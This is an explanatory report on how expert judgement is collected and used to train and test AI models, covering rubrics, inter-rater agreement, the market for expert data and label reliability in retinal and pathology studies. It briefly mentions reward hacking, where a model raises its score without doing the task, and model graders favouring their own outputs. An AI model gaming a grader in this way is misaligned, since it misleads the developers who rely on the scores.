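# Availability of Expert Feedback for Training and Evaluating AI Models

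## What expert feedback is and how models use it

Expert feedback is any judgement by a qualified person that developers use to train or test an AI model. A language model's treatment plan for a patient with colorectal cancer may read well and name plausible drugs, but someone still has to judge whether it is good. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists at UF Health, a Florida hospital system, evaluated 237 plans for 79 cases. Each case had two plans from language models and one from an oncologist, and the raters did not know which was which. They scored each plan from one to five on correctness, safety, completeness, readability and how up to date it was.

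A computer can check a sum, and it can often check a program by running it, but it has no such test for a cancer treatment plan, a legal brief or a proposal for an experiment. Those need experts in the field, who are scarce and expensive and often disagree with one another. The amount and form of expert judgement that reaches AI models limit what the models can learn and what anyone can verify about them.

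### From a verdict to a training signal

An oncologist who wants to improve the model could write the treatment plan herself. Developers use such worked answers in fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. A worked answer carries a lot of information, but *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) points out that experts tend to skip the steps they find obvious, so part of the reasoning is missing from the example.

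She could also read two drafts and pick the better one, which is quick. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed machine-written legal work both by comparing pairs and by scoring single pieces against a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7. The researchers had built quality differences into the texts, and lawyers comparing pairs preferred the text meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time. But a comparison doesn't record why one answer was better, whereas a rubric gives reasons. For the cancer plan, a rubric might award five points for checking the tumour's mutations before choosing an antibody drug, and deduct points for a dose the patient's kidneys could not clear. However, a rubric covers only what its author thought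 of in advance, and Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they would struggle to list.

Correcting a draft is less work for an expert than writing from scratch, and the changes show what was wrong with the draft. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical test, specialists reviewed a language model's proposed revisions to 1,030 grading criteria. They adopted the model's version for 80.7%, went back to the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote only 4.4% themselves. Two physicians then reviewed the result independently, and both approved 93.6% of the criteria. Some of that approval may reflect how easy it is to accept an existing draft. Expert corrections can still improve training. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on rubrics that doctors had edited did better than models trained on the unedited machine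 drafts.

Two further forms need less of the expert's time per use. An answer key is the set of answers a test treats as correct. Someone writes it once, and a program can then apply it many times. An outcome signal is what later happened, in this case whether the cancer came back. The outcome is not itself a judgement, but it often takes an expert to determine what happened and whether the plan contributed to it.

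Comparisons, rubrics and answer keys mostly enter training through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and methods differ mainly in where it comes from. In the older method, which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and that model scores the attempts. Where an answer key exists, a program can check each attempt against it. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use another language model, called a model grader, to decide which rubric criteria each attempt meets, and a formula turns the points into a single number. A model grader costs a small fraction of what a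 person does, but training then depends heavily on how good the grader is. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies this dependence as the drawback of extending reinforcement learning beyond answers that a program can check.

KMed-31B, a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, uses several of these forms at once. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) lists its training material:

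| Stage | Task | Feedback | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Medical consultations | Worked answers | 50,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Exam questions without answer options | Answer key | 9,300 |
| Reinforcement learning | Multiple-choice exam questions | Answer key | 15,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | Diagnosis from a case report | Published diagnosis | 13,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Medical consultations | Rubrics written in advance | 10,000 |
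| Reinforcement learning | Medical consultations | Rubrics regenerated during training | 2,000 |

The exam keys and published diagnoses come from human experts, but another language model, Kimi-K3, produced the worked answers and the rubrics written in advance, both for simulated consultations. NAVER's team took the range of complaints from the objectives of the Korean medical licensing examination, but no doctor judged the replies that the model learned from. Doctors' judgment was used in testing, when the team scored the finished model on HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) whose rubrics physicians wrote. On its hardest questions, the score rose from 22.95 to 41.87 when the model answered without extended reasoning. Testing uses the same forms of feedback as training, except that the score is reported instead of being used to train the model. Developers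 can therefore use scarce expert hours for testing and let machines supply most of the training feedback.

### What professions write down

Before receiving expert feedback, a language model learns from an enormous body of text. The medical, legal and scientific writing in it mostly records experts' conclusions and leaves out much of the judgement behind them. A textbook states what the field has settled. A court's judgment gives the result and the court's reasons, but not the arguments that counsel considered and cut from the brief. A patient record lists the diagnosis and the drugs, often very briefly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that the median clinical note at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi was some 400 to 600 characters long, which leaves little room to describe treatments the clinician considered and rejected.

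Records of mistakes are also incomplete. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had captured known cases of harm to hospitalised Medicare patients. The systems missed half of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Near misses are unlikely to be recorded more often.

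In science, publication filters out many null results and much practical knowledge. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites findings that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results in one set of publicly funded experiments. It also cites a comparison in which 96% of standard psychology papers reported a positive result, against 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes practical knowledge that never reaches a journal, such as which published recipe needs an undocumented adjustment, or which family of battery materials several laboratories have tried and abandoned.

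A very large corpus can therefore still contain little judgement. Judgement means choosing among options for reasons, and someone learning it needs to see the failed or rejected options as well as the chosen one. The published record keeps only the chosen one, so adding more text of the same kind doesn't supply the rest. Records of failed options do seem to be valuable where someone has kept them. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses picked better reaction conditions for new compounds than experienced chemists did.

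The gap may be smaller than it looks. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that experts' decisions reflect their unstated knowledge, and that a language model can infer the underlying rule from enough examples, even when the experts cannot put it into words. This may well work where both the decisions and the situations that prompted them are on record, but it cannot recover information that was never recorded, such as a failed synthesis that nobody logged.

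### Sparse, late and contested

Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics, gave about half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reads the patient record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. To find out whether the tool improved care, Korom and colleagues collected the missing judgement by recruiting 108 physicians to rate the visits from the written notes.

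Feedback is sparse when experts judge only a few of the items that matter. Of the nearly 40,000 visits the study covered, physicians rated 5,666, about one in seven, and only 1,387 visits got a second opinion. This is a generous effort by the standards of the field.

Feedback is late when the truth emerges long after the decision. Bisht and colleagues describe the range in research: a program can check a mathematical proof within seconds, a simulation of a new material takes hours and returns only a proxy for stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months and produce results that still need interpreting. Penda telephoned patients as early as the eighth day, yet about 60% of those outcomes were missing. The answers it did get were hard to interpret. Patients whose medicines the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, against 12.3%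 of the others), presumably because they had got the pills they came for. A model trained on that signal would learn to overprescribe. In law, a strong brief can similarly lose on bad facts, so Yang and colleagues reject case outcomes as a measure of quality.

A later randomised trial in the same network measured both expert judgements and patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high when the clinician had the tool. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The adjusted estimate leaned towards a benefit but was compatible with no effect. The trial cannot establish why the experts saw a clearer benefit than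 the patient outcomes showed. The experts may have been right about the plans, but most patients in primary care get better anyway, and two weeks may be too short to see the difference. Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

Feedback is contested when competent judges reach different verdicts on the same material. Penda's raters had training sessions, reference examples for every score and regular office hours. Even so, two physicians who rated the same treatment plan on a five-point scale gave scores within one point of each other only 67.1% of the time.

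### The arithmetic of agreement

Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who both say yes most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. If two raters each passed 80% of answers and their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

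Penda's physicians had a Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of this measure, of 0.223 when judging whether a treatment plan contained a real error. They found such errors in roughly half of the visits, so they would have agreed near 50% of the time by chance and actually agreed about 61% of the time.

One can also estimate how often each rater is right from how often two raters agree. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a true answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 75% then implies that p is about 85%, assuming that experts are right more than half the time. Without that assumption, p could equally be about 15%, because agreement alone doesn't show that anyone is right. Even a perfect model would match one such rater only about 85% of the time, so a model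 that scores 85% against a single expert's labels may have nothing left to learn from them. For the Penda physicians, the same calculation gives a p of about 74%.

Using more raters makes labels more accurate. If three people are each independently right 85% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 94% of the time. This is the argument for paying for a second and third opinion, or for adjudication, in which experts who disagree discuss the case until they settle on one label.

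These figures hold only if raters err independently. Suppose something misleads every rater in the same way on one question in ten, and their errors on the other questions are independent. Observed agreement of 75% then implies that each rater is right on only 75% of questions overall. The majority of three is right on 83% instead of 94%, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. The effect on testing is worse. A perfect model would match the three-rater majority on 83% of questions. A model that shared the raters' mistake but was right about everything else would match it on 93%, and so rank higher.

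Shared errors of this sort are easy to find. In the legal study, the better texts were also longer. When the researchers reversed the lengths and asked lawyers to judge again, they estimated that about two-thirds of the above-chance preference for the better text was associated with length. The researchers note that longer legal work may really be better, since it covers more of the awkward cases, but lawyers who simply liked length would also have agreed with each other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about research, noting that ten papers on one dataset do not amount to ten confirmations.

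Model graders make the problem worse, because one grader can repeat the same mistake across a thousand verdicts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is biased but has little noise. Averaging removes noise but not bias. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the Penda visits. On history-taking, GPT-4.1 came within one point of the physician's score 87.0% of the time, while two physicians came that close to each other 77.8% of the time. If errors are independent, a grader that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other must be right more often than they are. The two models' ratings also showed a larger fall in treatment errors with AI Consult (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did (12.7%). This could be because the models rated more accurately, since random mistakes make the difference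 between two groups look smaller. It could also be because AI Consult itself ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and language models are known to favour their own answers. Agreement figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Hospital admissions and deaths might, but they are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the estimate Agweyu and colleagues report.

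## How much expert work AI companies buy

Korom and colleagues recruited their own physicians for the Nairobi study, but companies that train large models often buy expert judgement from a supplier. One of the biggest is Mercor, in San Francisco, which started in 2023 as a service matching overseas engineers with technology firms. It changed its business to supply professionals who produce training data because AI developers kept asking for them, according to an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

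Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody said that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $2 billion in June 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes financial documents that put gross revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million, or about $102 million a month. An annualised $2 billion is about $167 million a month, so the two figures are consistent only if sales were rising steeply. Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. About 91% of gross revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

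Several competitors are of similar size. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier, according to The Information. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, a February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives, gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. Scale AI, an older company, took in about $870 million in 2024. Nobody has a reliable total, but *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI labs would spend over $10 billion on data that year, the vast majority of it from about five companies.

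### What the contractors do

The Verge's investigation follows Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her work in content marketing to AI and then joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other contractors then reviewed the result. A lawyer on such a project might write a tenant's question about an eviction notice, draft the advice she would give, and list the criteria for a good reply, such as naming the deadline for a response and asking how the landlord served the notice. Other projects involve grading, like Katya's second one, where she scored real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

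Katya's managers called the developer "the client" and didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. This secrecy protects the developer, but an expert who doesn't know who will read an answer has less information for deciding what a good answer contains.

Developers also use Mercor to get knowledge that firms won't sell. Foody told a conference that labs were hiring former senior staff of investment banks, consultancies and law firms instead of signing expensive contracts for those firms' data (Zeff, 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*). A former banker can explain from memory how her team valued a company, but she can't reproduce the drafts, corrections and abandoned deals in the bank's files.

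An AI system does the first screening of applicants. Contrary Research describes a 20-minute video interview in which a voice agent goes through the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions. Candidates can retake it up to three times, and for some roles they first do a written exercise with rubrics. Katya also had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. A background check can confirm a degree or a licence, but good judgement is much harder to establish in 20 minutes, particularly when the interviewer is a language model.

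Pay varies widely. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertisements across platforms. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Advertised rates are a poor guide to income because the work can stop without notice. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Futurism reports that Mercor once dismissed thousands of contractors, then took them back for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

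### Forty-two thousand hours a day

Mercor reports on its website that it pays out $4 million a day and that its professionals earn an average of more than $95 an hour. Dividing one by the other gives the volume of work:

$4,000,000 / $95 per hour ≈ 42,000 hours a day

This is nearly double what the company was buying earlier. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report of more than $2 million a day, which would have bought about 23,500 hours at $85 an hour.

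The estimate is consistent with the other published numbers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so 42,000 hours a day comes to roughly ten hours a week per person, which is plausible for a side job. Together they do the work of about 7,400 full-time employees. The payouts amount to $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of the revenue rate that Foody gave for June. If both figures describe the same period, a developer pays about $130 for each hour of work, and the expert receives $95 of that.

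Mercor also advertises a network of more than five million experts. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes them as paid to train AI models, but 30,000 people is 0.6% of five million, so most of the network has presumably signed up but is not currently working.

The total also doesn't show how much of the work is done by specialists. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with two or three years' experience or current master's students. They are screened through a three-minute conversation with the AI interviewer and a short paid test, and the listing calls them "experts" too. Suppose generalists earn $55 an hour and specialists $150. An average of $95 then means specialists work 42% of the hours. If specialists earn $300, the same average means they work only 16%. Mercor's daily 42,000 hours could therefore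 include about 17,700 hours from doctors, lawyers and their equivalents, or fewer than 7,000.

Hours are also a loose guide to how many judgements a developer gets. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took about two minutes to compare two documents. At that speed, one day's 42,000 hours of work would yield 1.3 million comparisons. If every contractor instead spent four hours writing each question with its answer and rubric, the same hours would yield about 10,500 sets.

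The payouts also don't show which professions the hours come from. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some indication by matching 29 public benchmarks to official lists of what people do in each job. Mercor counted an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks had five or more test questions, and 208 of 923 occupations qualified. These included five of the seven legal occupations but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells custom tests, so it has a reason to look for gaps, and it left out private benchmarks and those that models have already mastered. Developers keep most of the work they buy private, so the real coverage is probably wider, though it may well be just as uneven.

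### Finding experts and checking their work

Developers increasingly buy finished training tasks. Each task comes with an environment in which the model can act, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. A task sold exclusively to one lab costs four to five times as much as one the seller can also offer to others.

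At Mercor's average pay, $200 buys about two hours of an expert's time and $2,000 about 21, before engineering costs and profit. Much of that time goes into making the task usable. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because every attempt gets the same score. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be very hard or impossible. One way to find out is to have a second expert try to solve it without seeing the answer. The most valuable tasks are just beyond what the model can do, so they tend to need the most expert labour to check. The grader must also withstand reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing the task.

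One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality was hard. A researcher at a newer lab asked how anyone could be sure that contractors were not using language models. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, and that contractors have to install time-tracking software so that they don't cut corners.

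Nobody seems to know how often experts submit a language model's verdict as their own, and the usual quality check, inter-rater agreement, would tend to miss it. Suppose two lawyers judge the same answers independently and each is right 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of the answers. If both instead paste in the verdict of one language model that is right 70% of the time, they will agree on all of them. A buyer who relies on inter-rater agreement would think the labels had improved, even though their accuracy had fallen from 80% to 70%. Time-tracking software might catch a contractor who finishes too fast, but not one who leaves the document open for an hour before pasting in the model's verdict.

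AI assistance isn't harmful in itself. The specialists who built JHealthBench-L worked from a model's drafts, and the researchers published how often the specialists changed them. A buyer who doesn't know about the assistance can't work out how much the experts contributed, and pays $130 an hour for something a model could have supplied for almost nothing. The experts' verdicts may also repeat mistakes made by the model they are meant to correct.

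### Is expert data a bottleneck?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026) that human expert data underlies most of today's AI progress and will limit how fast it can continue. His guest, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees. Greenblatt later estimated that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend no more than about $100 million a year on human experts who make or label individual pieces of data.

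Greenblatt argues that companies spend far more on researchers, and above all on computing power for experiments, than on expert labour. Greenblatt also thinks that most labelling requires decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has, that training environments have improved mostly because of better AI and research into how to build them, and that skills carry over between fields. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic doesn't appear to employ many mathematicians or security specialists as labellers, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and security.

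Zhu and Kang seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They found that the combined 2024 revenues of data companies including Scale, Surge and Mercor were 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year. They expect the gap to widen, and conclude that expert data will become the bottleneck if the trend continues.

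These estimates, and two from people who favour more spending on data, do not measure the same thing:

| Source | What counts as data spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Human experts making or labelling individual items, but not research into better data | Hypothetical cap of $100 million a year per company |
| Zhu and Kang | All revenue of the main data companies in 2024 | 3.1 times the computing cost of six final training runs |
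| The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, an interview with the head of the data company Labelbox | Training data bought by each leading Western lab | Over $1 billion a year |
| willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data* | Sales of all data vendors, without labs' internal work | About $7 billion a year |

Zhu and Kang's comparison is lopsided because it sets everything the vendors sold, to any customer and for any model, against the computing for only the final training runs of six models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final runs. Zhu and Kang's two case studies also assume a price of $100 per example. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, they multiply that price by 140,000 training examples to get $14 million, against $500,000 for computing. The $14 million is what the examples would have cost if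 people had labelled them all, which Zhu and Kang don't establish.

Greenblatt is right about the proportions if all research computing is included. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so a data budget of $1 billion would be about 5% of that. Greenblatt also claims that spending on data isn't growing especially fast, which fits the vendors' figures less well. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came in at about 3.4 times its average rate in 2025. That is similar to the growth in spending on computing, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports is fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of Mercor's growth may be business taken from competitors, and Handshake's hundredfold rise is mostly due to starting from almost nothing.

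Expert work can be important even if it takes a small share of the budget. This is the best argument on Patel's side, and it doesn't depend on Zhu and Kang's arithmetic. Computing power spent on reinforcement learning improves a model only if the tasks are good, and in fields such as finance or law those tasks depend on experts' criteria. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each training task, more than most tasks cost to make, so a carelessly made $200 task can waste computing worth twelve times its price.

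*A Stargate for Data* makes the strongest version of this argument, predicting that spending on data will rise more than tenfold by 2030. According to a passage quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, human experts already make a large fraction of the hard tasks in reinforcement learning, and labs should come to spend about as much on data as on computing as the free text on the internet runs out. Private data also stays with whoever collected it, whereas every lab can buy the same chips. The Stargate essay's claim that spending is already heading towards parity is hard to reconcile with its own figure of $7 billion for data, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Its point about private data is more convincing, and the trade in former bankers' knowledge is an example.

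Greenblatt's estimate could also be right even if expert data is indispensable. At $130 an hour, a lab capped at $100 million a year could still buy about 770,000 hours of expert work. A sensible lab would cut its least useful projects first, so the hours it lost would probably matter much less than the first few hundred thousand. The 25% figure is Greenblatt's judgement and isn't based on an experiment.

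The argument about transfer between fields is harder to assess. Mathematics is a weak test of it, because programs can check so much of the work that a model needs few expert labels whether or not skills transfer from other fields. Medicine is a better test. KMed-31B improved although no doctor had judged the replies it learned from, which supports Greenblatt's view, but the model that wrote its worked answers may have learned from doctors. In ClinAlign, rubrics that doctors had edited produced better models than unedited ones. I think these results suggest that machines can now supply most of the training feedback in a field like medicine, while experts still add some improvement. But two studies are weak evidence for that, and neither measured how much expert time the improvement was worth.

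### Many rivals, one supplier

The leading labs buy from the same few companies, so a problem at one supplier can affect several labs at once. In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through malware hidden in LiteLLM, a widely used software tool. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its contractors in June, says that the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects may also have leaked. Such material would be valuable to a competitor, since any rubrics in it would show what a customer wants its model to learn.

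Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers in July. Mercor's revenue reached the $2 billion rate within three months of the breach. Labs can also use other vendors or their own staff, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. The fact that so many stayed with Mercor suggests that a supplier of this size is hard to replace quickly, although they may also have judged that the damage was already done.

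### When experts are hard to reach

Most teams that build AI tools can't buy thousands of hours of experts' time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such team managed. For 12 weeks in 2025, a researcher worked alongside three developers at a US university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who gave this kind of advice every day.

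The developers first hoped to record real consultations but dropped the idea because recording might have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly and damaged the service. They then staged conversations with four participants, but these produced few transcripts, which needed heavy editing. Finally, they built a simulator in which a language model played the lecturer and experts typed their advice. Eighteen paid experts produced just over 130 dialogues this way. One expert could manage only two or three at a sitting before the questions became repetitive.

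The team had enough real dialogues for testing but too few for fine-tuning, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. Nobody checked the synthetic dialogues directly before the team fine-tuned the chatbot on them, because there wasn't enough time.

Testing followed the same pattern. The team used nine hours of expert time, from six expert places in three 90-minute workshops, to improve the criteria for a model grader. Several participants had trouble remembering that they were there to judge the criteria and not the chatbot. The team then asked experts to score the chatbot's replies, but reading whole conversations and justifying each score proved too tedious. The developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. They adjusted the grader's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. They paid less attention to criteria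 on which most scores were perfect, because those did not distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model, although such criteria can matter a great deal to teachers.

This was a single small team. A commercial developer with a larger budget could have paid for more scoring, but money would not have solved all of the team's problems. The best evidence of expert judgement was in confidential conversations. One expert remarked that the simulator was getting "all my tips and tricks". The experts took part because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable giving their expertise to a for-profit company.

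## Specialist labels and patient outcomes in medical scans

A medical scan is quicker to judge than a chatbot's conversation because a doctor looks at one image and picks a category, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Developers have therefore collected hundreds of thousands of specialist labels for scans (a label is the answer a person attaches to one example), and researchers have measured in detail how reliable those labels are.

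### Half a million grades

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Clinics photograph the back of the eye, and a grader places each photograph on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The step from mild to moderate matters most in screening, because a patient with moderate disease needs closer follow-up than a yearly check. The choice between those two grades can depend on whether a red dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel wall) or a small haemorrhage.

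In 2015 Google paid 54 ophthalmologists, some of them final-year trainees, to grade 128,175 retinal photographs between three and seven times each. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) report in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* that the average grader graded 9,774 photographs, which makes about 528,000 grades in eight months. Half the graders graded about 2,000 or fewer, while one graded 62,508.

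The team trained a neural network on these grades and tested it on new photographs. Seven or eight ophthalmologists, chosen for their consistency when grading the same image twice, judged each test photograph. Their majority vote was the reference standard, the judgement or measurement that researchers treat as the truth. Photographs counted as referable if they showed moderate or worse disease, or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. On the larger of two test sets, with its threshold set for screening, the network flagged 97.5% of the photographs that the majority had called referable and left 93.4% of the rest unflagged.

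On average, any two of these ophthalmologists agreed on 95.9% of the photographs. But most of the photographs showed healthy eyes, and the ophthalmologists agreed much less often on those showing disease. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the referable photographs, compared with 85.6% of the others.

Gulshan and colleagues also tested where extra grades per photograph help. Adding them to the training photographs brought no improvement, presumably because random mistakes average out over so many images. Extra grades did help on the photographs used to compare versions of the network. When the researchers scored an unchanged network against a single grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5 grades, its measured performance fell by 36% because the labels were a worse measure of it.

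### What a vote misses

Google's next study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), settled disagreements by discussion. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs separately, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until all three agreed. After discussion, they graded 210 photographs as showing moderate disease or worse. A majority vote of their original grades would have missed 25 of these, including 22 that it would have recorded as showing no disease.

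The table compares several graders' grades with the adjudicated grades. A false alarm is a photograph that a grader rated moderate or worse but the panel did not.

| Who graded | Moderate or worse disease found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 74.4–82.1% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% | 0.6% |
| One general ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 0.9–2.5% |
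| Majority of three general ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 1.9% |
| Google's new network | 97.1% | 7.7% |

Google had set the network to detect more cases of disease, even if that meant more false alarms, so the last row is not directly comparable with the doctors' results.

A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 photographs on which the general ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm (36%). Another 20% of the differences were over artefacts, such as a speck of dust on the camera lens. The same speck appears in many photographs, and several graders can mistake it for disease, but one who recognises it can persuade the others in a discussion.

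The specialists' discussions also showed that they had been following different rules. Some had counted fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, although the protocol set the limit at one. Where the official scale was too vague to settle a case, the three agreed on tighter definitions. They said they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in the clinic. Their labels were therefore more consistent than ordinary diagnoses, but partly because they followed rules they had agreed among themselves.

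Adjudication is slow, so Google used it sparingly. Google trained the new network on nearly 1.7 million photographs with existing grades, and the specialists adjudicated only 3,737 more, or 0.22% of the total. The team used those only to choose settings, such as the resolution of the input images, and not to train the network.

Better labels made it easier to see which settings helped. Krause and colleagues scored the network by the probability that it would rank a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one. Sharper images improved this score for mild or worse disease by only about 1% when the network was judged by majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was judged by the adjudicated grades. Microaneurysms, which could fill a single pixel or less at the old resolution, probably explain much of the difference. The voters often missed them, so a network that correctly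 spotted one would have been marked wrong.

The final network scored 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for the 2016 design. It also had more training data and a newer architecture, and Krause and colleagues did not report a version tuned on majority votes alone. Their results show that a small adjudicated set helps developers choose between versions, but not how much of the improvement came from using that set.

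Developers could use adjudication more efficiently by reserving it for difficult images. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study that predicted which retinal photographs experts would disagree about, with a score of 0.78 on the same kind of scale. A developer could send the photographs likely to cause disagreement to a panel and use one grade for each of the rest. However, experts who all make the same mistake don't disagree, so the panel would never see photographs in which dust misleads every expert.

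### A consensus is also a judgement

Pathologists can disagree about a biopsy even though they examine the tissue itself under a microscope instead of relying on a photograph. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 practising US pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from a pool of 240. Three internationally recognised specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case. The pathologists matched it in 75.3% of readings. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without amounting to cancer. They gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%.

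Overall agreement would be higher in ordinary practice. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case, couldn't ask for a second opinion and received no shared definitions. The disagreement can still cause harm, because a diagnosis of atypia can lead to years of extra scans or preventive drugs.

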